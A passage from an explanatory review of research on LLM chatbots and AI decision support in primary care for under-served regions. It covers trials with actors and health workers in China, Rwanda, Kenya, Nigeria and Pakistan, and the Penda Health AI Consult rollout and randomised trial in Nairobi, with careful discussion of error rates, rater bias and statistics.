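The local providers missed three-quarters of the diagnoses. They were less likely to recommend something harmful, but mainly because they recommended so little. They suggested 0.65 medicines per visit, compared with 5.50 for ChatGPT-4o and 5.92 for DeepSeek R1. Unnecessary tests and medicines made up about the same share of the chatbots' recommendations as of the physicians'. Si and colleagues suspect that the chatbots over-prescribe because nobody holds them to account and because their training data may reward exhaustive investigation.

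*Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* reports a larger experiment in Henan with similar scripts. Physicians diagnosed 30.6% of 248 cases correctly, compared with 99.2% for DeepSeek R1 and 94.0% for ChatGPT-4o. When only the first diagnosis counted, DeepSeek scored 87.5% and ChatGPT 76.2%. The physicians recognised 56.5% of the angina cases but only 4.8% of the asthma cases. They were also marked harshly, since "myocardial ischaemia" (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) counted as a wrong answer for angina even though it causes the pain. A patient with that diagnosis might well have ended up in the right hospital.

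The chatbots in this experiment did ask questions. In one consultation, an actor told DeepSeek that he was 58 and that his chest pain had become much worse over the past week. It replied with a numbered list of questions, starting with where the pain was and whether it spread to the shoulder, back, arm or jaw. The actor had memorised answers to such questions, but a real patient might answer two and ignore the rest.

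Trained actors therefore remove the first and last steps of self-diagnosis. They describe the symptoms clearly, and they don't have to decide what to do afterwards, because the researchers score the chatbot's answer rather than the patient's. This is why a chatbot can look excellent in the Henan study but useless in the Oxford one. The Oxford participants gave only about 36% as many correct answers as their models could give alone. If users in Henan lost the same proportion, DeepSeek's score would fall from 99.2% to roughly 36%, only slightly above the physicians' 30.6%. The loss may be smaller with a newer model that asks more questions. The physicians' score would also fall if their patients described their symptoms unclearly, but a physician at least makes the diagnosis and the decision for the patient.

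### Teaching people to use a chatbot

A short lesson might reduce how much information users lose. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, using P&P Care, a Chinese chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It asks about the user's history, symptoms and lifestyle, then offers one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggests examinations and preventive steps.

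The researchers designed it with 12 patients, eight carers and 16 health workers, who tried existing health chatbots and described what was hard about them. In a role swap, researchers pretended to be patients who read poorly, while community members acted as designers and decided what a good consultation should look like. Older people said they didn't know how to begin and worried that a wrong answer would ruin the consultation. Most patients cared more about living with a disease long term than about treating one episode.

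These conversations led to videos of 30 seconds or less on how to start a consultation, end it, manage its length and steer it towards what the user wants to know. The researchers also added voice input, after 12 of 20 people in a first pilot preferred it, and changed the software after poor connections cut off many consultations in mountain villages. The first group of designers all came from Beijing, so rural people gave feedback mainly through the later pilots.

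The trial took place in 11 provinces in March 2025 and included 2,113 people, 59% of them rural. Everyone consulted the same chatbot about their own recent or current health problems, but only half watched the lessons first. Trained assessors, who didn't know which group each person was in, read the conversations and scored how aware each person was of their health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, on a scale that goes up to 5. People who watched the lessons also had longer conversations, which the assessors rated as clearer and more complete.

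The lessons improved the conversations, but the score of 2.95 was below the target of 3.5 that the researchers had set while developing the chatbot. The lessons raised scores by 0.73 points in urban areas but only 0.53 in rural areas, where doctors are scarcer. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people, which suggests that age alone need not keep people from using a chatbot well.

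People in the two groups rated their own awareness almost equally, at 3.79 with the lessons and 3.72 without. Assessors rated both groups much lower, though the lessons narrowed the gap. A pleasant consultation can evidently leave people overconfident, and an overconfident person may put off going to a clinic.

Li and colleagues credit codesign for much of the chatbot's success. The trial can't test that, because both groups used the chatbot designed with community members. It also had no usual-care group, because, the researchers explained, there were too few physicians and many were reluctant to record their consultations. The trial therefore shows that lessons improve the use of this chatbot, but not whether the chatbot is better than a village clinic or than nothing.

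The researchers later tried to fill the gap with 110 recorded conversations from rural clinics and urban health centres. Physicians rated the quality of diagnosis at 4.13 out of 5 for P&P Care with lessons and 2.86 for the clinics. However, the clinic patients were different people with different problems. The clinic conversations also averaged about 260 words, compared with nearly 1,500 for P&P Care with lessons, so the raters had much more to reward in the chatbot's conversations. In 39% of the clinic visits, the clinician also examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest or measuring blood pressure. The chatbot cannot do this, and raters can give little credit for it when they judge a written conversation.

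P&P Care's awareness score is a process measure. The researchers did not follow people to see whether they sought care, took the right treatment or recovered. Studies in this field often lack such follow-up. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that research on chatbots for managing chronic disease relied mainly on what users said about them, along with ratings of the chatbots' answers and short tests run by researchers.

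### Choosing a fair comparison

Whether a chatbot is good enough depends on what the person would do without it. Medical guidelines are a useful standard for finding a chatbot's mistakes, but almost no care in an under-served region meets them, so a chatbot that falls short of them can still be an improvement.

For people who cannot see a good doctor, a chatbot should be compared with the care they can get. In rural India, three out of four people who seek primary care go to informal providers instead of licensed doctors or formal clinics, according to a study that Si and colleagues cite. Qualified providers may not be much better than the chatbot. In earlier studies, primary care providers in China, India and Kenya correctly diagnosed between 12% and 52% of cases presented by actors. In Chinese cities, the alternative may be a well-trained doctor with very little time. *More than Decision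 Support* (2026) describes patients who compete for appointments at crowded hospitals, wait for hours and then get a very short consultation. They may want a chatbot to help them prepare for the visit or make sense of it later.

The Oxford trial had the right comparison in principle, because people in the control group did whatever they would normally do at home. But they had fast internet and the NHS website, which is free, written in their own language and fitted to their own health service. A mother in a hill village may have only a neighbour's opinion and a shopkeeper's tablets. A chatbot could easily be more useful to her than to someone in the UK, because her alternatives are worse. It could also be less useful, if she has never typed a question into a device or the chatbot handles her language badly. The UK results can't show which effect is stronger in her village.

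The comparison also changes if people use a chatbot in place of a clinic they could have reached. The Henan physicians made many mistakes, but a clinic can measure the oxygen in a child's blood, give an injection and call for transport. People who stay at home because a chatbot reassured them go without these services. Those who couldn't have reached the clinic anyway lose nothing by asking, unless the advice leads them to buy the wrong drugs or delay a journey they would otherwise have made.

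Even with the right comparison, a count of correct answers can be misleading. Suppose that 100 people in a remote valley have a fever, and ten of them are dangerously ill. Without a chatbot, five of the ten go to the clinic, and so do 20 of the other 90. With a chatbot, seven of the ten go, and so do 40 of the others. Two more dangerously ill people reach the clinic, but 20 more people make a needless journey, so the number who make the right choice falls from 75 to 57 and the chatbot appears to have done harm. If the clinic has the drugs to save those two, many people would accept the extra journeys. They might not if the extra visitors use up the nurse's day or the clinic has no drugs.

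A trial for under-served regions would therefore need to offer a chatbot in some villages and not in others, let people in both groups do what they normally do, and record who reached care, what they spent and who recovered. A villager with a phone can try a free chatbot at little cost and may have no alternative. But a health ministry has to pay for testing, translation and support, so it would also want to compare the chatbot with other uses of the same money, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses or another community health worker, who can visit a sick child and count her breaths.

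## Can AI advice prepare health workers for tasks usually done by doctors?

Unlike the participants in the Oxford trial, a community health worker can count a child's breaths and run a malaria test, and she knows from her training which symptoms to look for. But her training usually leaves out many conditions that a doctor would know about, and she often has nobody to ask about them. An LLM might supply that knowledge, and she may be able to use it better than a frightened parent could.

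### From a spoken question to a decision

Suppose a health worker in rural Rwanda visits a two-year-old who has had a fever for three days and is breathing fast. She describes the child aloud in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and asks what to do. Speech-recognition software turns her speech into text, and another program may translate it into English, the language in which most LLMs work best. Some systems then search the national treatment guidelines for passages on fever and breathing in young children and pass them to the LLM with the question, a method called retrieval. The LLM writes an answer, which the software translates back if necessary. The worker then decides whether to treat the child at home or send the family to a health centre.

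Each step can introduce an error. If speech recognition transcribes "three days" as "three weeks", the LLM may give a good answer to the wrong question. Retrieval makes the advice less likely to reflect American or British practice, but only if the search finds the right passage and the health ministry keeps its guidelines up to date.

Rwanda already has an older type of decision support. Its community health workers follow national rules for common conditions, and a smartphone app containing these rules had reached 1,500 workers by December 2024 (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*). The app follows a fixed decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question until the app recommends a treatment or a referral.

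A decision tree is predictable because officials can check every branch before release and the same answers always lead to the same advice. The app can also require the worker to enter a breathing rate before continuing. But Menon and colleagues worry that Rwanda's tree handles unusual symptoms badly and leaves out too many conditions. An LLM can respond to any question, but it may give advice without the breathing rate if the worker forgets to mention it. A ministry could keep the tree for common childhood illnesses and offer an LLM for everything else.

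### Questions from Rwandan health workers

The largest test of LLM advice for community health workers used questions from the workers themselves. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 workers in four Rwandan districts. The workers spent a day learning to describe a patient's symptoms and history, the worker's own view of the problem and what the worker had done about it. Over the next three weeks, they submitted 7,143 voice recordings about typical patients. Local nurses rejected 1,534 because they were inaudible, lacked important details or did not follow the format, which left 5,609.

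The largest category of these questions was "other", with 1,613 (29%), compared with 1,133 about malaria and 802 about the health of mothers and newborns. This was the case even though the researchers had told the workers to keep to their official duties, so a decision tree built around those duties may miss many of the problems they meet.

The researchers put the questions to five LLMs. They also paid 14 general practitioners (GPs) and six senior nurses to answer them, to simulate health workers phoning a clinician for advice. Six senior doctors then rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, missing information, possible harm and fit with local conditions. The researchers dropped 18 questions because the raters could not resolve their disagreements.

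In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o (4.53) and o3-mini (4.49). DeepSeek R1 scored 4.16, and Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model, scored 3.99. All five scored significantly higher than the clinicians, and Gemini-2 beat the GPs by an average of 0.83 points. The clinicians wrote short answers, and the GPs scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important.

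The raters judged about a fifth of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's answers were unusable, and the other four models lost an average of 0.15 points but still scored higher than the clinicians. A tool in daily use would probably lose more, because in the study linguists corrected every transcript against its recording before the models received it. Translation is improving quickly. The linguists had to correct 79% of the English translations from the researchers' first program, but only about 4% of those from GPT-4o.

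An LLM's answer cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda. Kinyarwanda costs more because LLMs break its text into more pieces, and companies charge by the piece. The GPs received $5.43 per answer and the nurses $3.80. Checking the LLMs' advice would cost far more than producing it, since raters received $9.17 per assessment. If each of Rwanda's community health workers asked one question every working day, expert checks would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of that price.

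AI could do some of the checking. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs grade the answers to the Rwandan questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, cost about 12 cents per answer, and its grades matched the human raters' on only four of the 11 criteria. None of the five found demographic bias in any of roughly 3,000 answers, although some of the human raters did. The researchers used simple prompts without Rwandan guidelines, so a better-designed checker might do better.

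The Rwandan test shows that LLMs can write better answers than a telephone adviser, but most community health workers don't have one. The raters did not score the workers' own decisions, so the test can't show how much the advice would have improved them.

### Junior doctors and LLMs in Kenya

A Kenyan test of similar design found an even larger gap. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, asked 145 nurses in three counties to write vignettes from their work, on topics from mental health to emergencies in children. In a workshop, 51 doctors wrote replies by hand. More than half of the doctors had under a year's experience, which is common among those who advise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. Six family physicians then rated the replies of the doctors and five LLMs to 507 of the vignettes,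 without being told the source of each reply.

| Average score out of 5, from Mwaniki and colleagues | Doctors | Range across the five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Including critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Avoiding unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
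| Avoiding demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

OpenAI's o3 did best on most criteria, but all five models had similar scores. One of them was MedGemma, a small open-weight model from Google that a clinic could run on its own modest computer, without sending patients' details abroad. For the three models that the researchers could price, an answer cost between 0.8 and 1.7 cents, compared with about $3.35 for a doctor's answer.

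However, the doctors and the models had different tasks. The researchers asked the doctors to write as if they were advising a nurse, who would already know the routine parts of care. They told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to answer as well as it could. Half of the doctors' replies were under 100 words, while the models' median lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Longer answers naturally omit less, but a nurse with a convulsing child may only have time for a short one. Mwaniki and colleagues accept that some of the doctors' low scores may reflect sensible decisions about what a clinic can do.

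The nurses wrote in English, the language of their training and of Kenyan guidelines, so the results apply better to them than to community health workers who work mainly in Swahili or another local language.

### Advice in the hands of health workers

In the Rwandan and Kenyan tests, the LLMs answered alone. Researchers in Nigeria and Pakistan gave LLMs to health workers and scored the workers' own answers.

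*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run in Lagos in March 2024 with ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The participants were 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers. The extension workers hold a diploma, so they have more training than most community health workers. Each participant answered 15 questions about pregnancy, newborns, contraception and sexually transmitted infections, all of which women had asked at an outreach event. They answered first with their normal sources, then again with ChatGPT.

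Four clinicians rated the 1,080 answers. With ChatGPT, the median scores for completeness and empathy rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. Median scores for accuracy and safety were 4 with or without it, though scores shifted upwards. The extension workers' median for overall preference rose from 3 to 4, matching the doctors' median without ChatGPT. Eight women who used mDoc, the health-coaching company behind the study, compared pairs of answers. They trusted the answer written with ChatGPT more in 60% of comparisons, and in 70% when the author was an extension worker.

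These gains may be partly due to the study's design. Everyone first answered the questions without ChatGPT, so they had already practised when they answered them again with it. Most participants also pasted the question into ChatGPT unchanged, so the ratings may reflect the chatbot's writing more than the workers' judgment. The assisted answers were 60% longer and used more complex language. Extension workers reported disagreeing with ChatGPT less often than doctors and nurses did, which is a concern because the people with the least training may also find its mistakes hardest to spot.

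The trial in Pakistan, published in *Nature Health*, randomly assigned 58 licensed physicians to work with GPT-4o or with conventional resources. Those using GPT-4o averaged 71% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for the others, according to LUMS, the researchers' university in Lahore. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, apparently an earlier account of the same trial, reports 60 physicians and trial dates of December 2024 to May 2025.

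An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes and had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so these physicians, like the members of the public in Oxford, did much worse with the model than it did by itself. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

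Training might explain why the physicians in Pakistan gained more. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), which appears to be the trial's registration, required every participant to complete at least ten hours of instruction in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and judging the output. But both groups had this training, so the trial can't show how much it contributed. The trial also used GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4. And if the two sets of cases were about equally hard, the physicians in Pakistan had much more room to improve.

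The Pakistani result is the best evidence in this group that AI advice can improve a health worker's reasoning, because the researchers assigned the tool at random. But the participants were qualified doctors, who could recognise a strange suggestion and knew how to act on a good one. A community health worker would have to learn those skills as well as how to use the tool.

### How far to trust the ratings

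Apart from the Pakistani trial, these results depend on clinicians' opinions of written answers, and the clinicians often disagreed. In Kenya, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from -0.10 to 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure tends to be low when nearly all scores are high, as the models' were, but agreement on the doctors' replies was also weak for some criteria.

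Raters may also reward style. Williams and colleagues found that human raters of the Rwandan answers slightly favoured longer ones. An increase in length of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation between answers, raised the odds of a better score by about 20%. This could explain some of the models' lead, especially in Kenya, where their answers were several times as long as the doctors'.

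The same analysis found that human raters favoured answers written by other humans, with odds of a better score about 2.65 times as high. This estimate comes from a statistical model and is hard to reconcile with the clinicians' lower average scores, but it gives no sign that raters were biased towards the LLMs. The LLMs' advantage in writing advice is therefore probably real, though smaller than the raw scores suggest.

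### Real consultations and field pilots

Real consultations are messier than questions that a worker has prepared after a day's training. Menon and colleagues designed a study in which 100 community health workers in two Rwandan districts would record about 800 visits on their phones. In one district many workers already had the rule-based app, while in the other they used paper. Software transcribes each conversation and translates it into English. GPT-4 decides whether to refer the patient, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. Its output doesn't affect the patient's care. Panels of three GPs judge the referral decisions of both the worker and the model, first from the transcript alone and then after learning how the patient was doing five or 14 days later.

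Unlike the earlier Rwandan test, this design compares an LLM with what health workers decide without one. Recruitment began in July 2025, and the published protocol contains no results. The study excludes emergencies, where a wrong decision about referral could do the most harm. GPT-4 receives only the conversation and cannot ask the patient anything. If a worker sees that a child's chest sinks with each breath but doesn't say so aloud, neither GPT-4 nor the panel will receive that information.

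A pilot in four Ugandan districts used AI for a narrower task, helping to track illnesses that cause fever. The system agreed closely with the judgments of Village Health Teams, Uganda's community health workers, according to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026). Medic (2025), a non-profit that builds software for community health workers, announced a project with a similar aim in Uganda and Kenya, in which AI helps workers interpret malaria tests. Tracking fevers can reveal an outbreak early, but it is a different task from advising on a patient's treatment.

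Close agreement between an AI system and health workers is reassuring only if the workers are right. Suppose both diagnose malaria in the same 90 children with fever, but 20 of them actually have pneumonia. They would agree perfectly, but 20 children may get the wrong drug. This is a realistic worry in Uganda. Charles Olaro, the director general of health services, said in allAfrica's *Why Some Diseases Are Missed in Uganda's Health System* (2026) that health workers are likely to assess a patient with fever for malaria because it is so common, which can delay discovering other diseases. A stronger pilot would compare both the AI's and the workers' diagnoses with an independent one.

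### Examination, drugs and authority

Doing a doctor's task requires knowing what to do, finding the relevant signs, having the treatment at hand and being allowed to give it. A written test of advice covers very little beyond the first of these, so trials that follow patients, such as those in Kenya and Lesotho, matter more than any benchmark.

An LLM that relies on a worker's description can use only what she has noticed and reported. It can remind her to look for a stiff neck, but she has to know how to check for one and what it feels like. In the Rwandan test, nurses removed about a fifth of the questions before any model answered, including those with too little information for a clinician to give sound advice, but nobody would remove such questions in a village. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions could recover some missing details, but the Rwandan and Kenyan tests allowed only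 one question and one answer.

Even excellent advice is of limited use without medicines. Researchers at Makerere University evaluated Village Health Teams in three areas of central Uganda and found that training, financial support and community trust had improved. But only about a third of the teams had first-aid supplies in 2026, according to *Drug shortages limit village health teams' ability to treat children* (Musenze, 2026). *Medicine shortages undermining village health teams* (Jjumba, 2026) reports that persistent shortages stop the teams from treating sick children when families need them most. If an LLM tells a health worker that a child needs an antibiotic and she has none, she can only refer the child. The advice may still help her judge how urgent the journey is, which is useful if the nearest clinic is a day's walk away and has the drug.

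Rules on what health workers may treat also limit the benefit of AI advice. Rwanda's community health workers can treat only some common conditions, so an LLM may recommend a drug they aren't allowed to give. The two blood pressure trials described earlier suggest that this authority matters, since only the one in China, where health workers could start drugs and adjust doses themselves, showed a benefit. A ministry that wants community health workers to do more of a doctor's work would have to decide which extra treatments they may give, keep those treatments in stock and arrange supervision. An LLM can help provide the medical knowledge, and perhaps some of the supervision, for less than two cents a question.

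## Do patients fare better when their health worker uses AI?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers see more than 1,000 patients a day, many from low-income neighbourhoods. Since early 2024 they have had AI Consult, a decision support tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their work. Researchers have studied the tool in everyday use, during a staged rollout and in a randomised trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the trial as one of the first to test whether this kind of AI improves patients' health, not just clinicians' performance.

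### A button that clinicians often left alone

Penda had used simpler software before, adding reminders based on decision trees to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that these reminders, together with other work on quality, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they covered only some common conditions. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, could comment on any case. A clinician clicked a button, chose a type of feedback and received a written reply based on the patient's record.

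In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from system logs that clinicians used the button in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. In interviews, clinicians said they used it mainly for difficult or unclear cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. The tool therefore couldn't help a clinician who was confident but wrong, so Obong’o and colleagues recommended looking for designs that offer help without the clinician having to request it.

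Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined this first version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines and 3.4% contained false or invented statements. GPT-4o read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

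The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable drug or omitted an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians followed at least part of this advice in 67 of these visits (58%). The clinicians' first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the tool helped them remove or reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%). In 62% of all visits, clinicians made no changes in response to the tool.

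It is somewhat unfair to conclude from these figures that clinicians preferred bad advice to good. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions by the tool, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing a plan. The researchers found no patient harmed by the tool.

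### A check that runs by itself

Penda rebuilt AI Consult in January 2025 to check every visit automatically. When a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, without the patient's name. It also sends instructions that describe Kenyan guidelines, local diseases and what Penda's clinics can offer. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

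A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still reject the advice.

Korom and colleagues describe how much depended on when the tool checked the record and how readily it raised alerts. Penda first had it check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The designers set the tool to raise a red alert when vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, were missing. They were more lenient about incomplete medical histories, because stricter rules would have produced so many pop-ups that clinicians might have stopped reading them.

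Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case where the tool worked well. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert for his high heart rate prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The tool could help because someone had measured and entered the heart rate, Njeri knew what a murmur sounds like, and a specialist was available.

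### Fewer errors, after some coaching

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

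After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that, by the panel's standards, clinicians made a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and in about half of visits with it.

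The tool made little difference before clinicians received coaching. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Clinicians who could see the red alerts left them unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who couldn't see them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, compared with 40% among those who couldn't. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning from it.

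However, the panel judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some apparent errors in the group without it may have been good care that nobody wrote down. Physicians who rated the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians, so independent confirmation was important.

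The patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda got answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Patients' opinions can also be a poor guide to quality. Those who were given unsuitable medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who were given only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted medicine and got it.

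Penda's safety reports from the period include two deaths that clinicians might have prevented by acting on the tool's alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with a low oxygen level, whose clinician did have the tool. It produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always display, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

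### The randomised trial

The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

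Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. They were 94 divided by 4,560, or 0.0206, without AI and 102 divided by 4,591, or 0.0222, with AI. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. The unadjusted ratio is about 1.08, which means that the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 means that the odds were 23% lower with AI after adjustment. Its confidence interval shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, from odds 45% lower with AI to 8% higher.

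The raw and adjusted ratios point in opposite directions because they make different comparisons. The raw ratio pools all the patients. The adjusted ratio takes account of the clinic and the clinical officer, so it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. This matters because the groups were spread very unevenly. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If a clinic has sicker patients and also more officers with AI, its extra failures make AI look worse than it is. An invented example shows how far this can go:

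| Invented example | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 patients (3.0%) | 8 in 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 8 in 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 in 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 in 1,000 (1.6%) |

Patients in the example do better with AI at both clinics, but AI looks harmful when the clinics' results are combined. Something similar, though less extreme, probably happened in Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues' estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each was very imprecise. The adjusted ratio is the better guide, but it comes from a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the group with AI had eight more failures than the group without it.

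The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Better notes and similar prescriptions

The tool clearly improved several process measures. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to officers who had AI. Compared with officers who didn't have it, their odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan.

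Prescribing did not measurably change. The odds ratio was 0.86 (interval 0.48 to 1.55) for correct use of antibiotics and 0.76 (interval 0.17 to 3.43) for wrongly prescribing malaria drugs. These intervals are too wide to exclude a large change in either direction. Officers in the two groups were also about equally likely to diagnose and treat high blood pressure, and to diagnose malnutrition in children and refer them to a nutritionist.

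In an analysis that the researchers added later, AI was associated with 15 cents less spending on antibiotics per patient, a saving larger than the tool's running cost of four cents. Officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics without prescribing them less often. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both.

The physicians also audited 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%.

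In 716 of the 1,000 cases, the physicians thought that the officer's response to the alert was not justified. Officers fully agreed with the alert in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the 716 they rejected good advice or followed only part of it. Njeri's account reflects better on her colleagues. She told Michigan Public that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helped her only about half the time.

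### Why better care on paper did not show up in patients

The simplest explanation is that AI Consult improves records and makes no useful difference to health. The trial rules out a large benefit with some confidence. Its adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five per 1,000 would still matter on a large scale, since it would mean 2,000 fewer failures over Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

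But the trial was too small to detect a benefit of that size. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for software that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers decided against a larger trial because of the cost and effort.

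The rollout study suggests that a realistic effect might be small. About 57% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial that followed. Most of those errors therefore caused no detectable harm within two weeks. Even if errors caused every failure and AI prevented 13% of failures, as it did with errors, failures would fall only from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. A trial of 9,000 patients would probably be too small to detect that difference.

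Many common conditions also clear up by themselves, so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly, according to a researcher at the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported some of the trial's authors. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, he might have seemed no worse 14 days later, and a trial like this one could have counted his visit as a success.

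Officers' reluctance to follow the advice may have reduced the effect further. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the rollout study most of the improvement came after Penda began coaching staff. A clinic network that does the same might get more from AI Consult than the trial suggests. But the rollout study did not clearly show that patients felt better either, so coaching is not proven to help them.

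The comparison group may also have been unusually good. All the clinics had had access to the first version of AI Consult since 2024, and half of the clinicians in the rollout study had used the new version until days before the trial. Some officers in the comparison group had probably already learned from the tool, and they could pick up ideas from colleagues who still had it, which would make the two groups more alike.

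The trial probably found no clear benefit mainly because there were few failures and many illnesses pass without treatment. AI could therefore have helped some patients without the trial detecting it, but this is not evidence that it did.

### From Nairobi's clinics to villages

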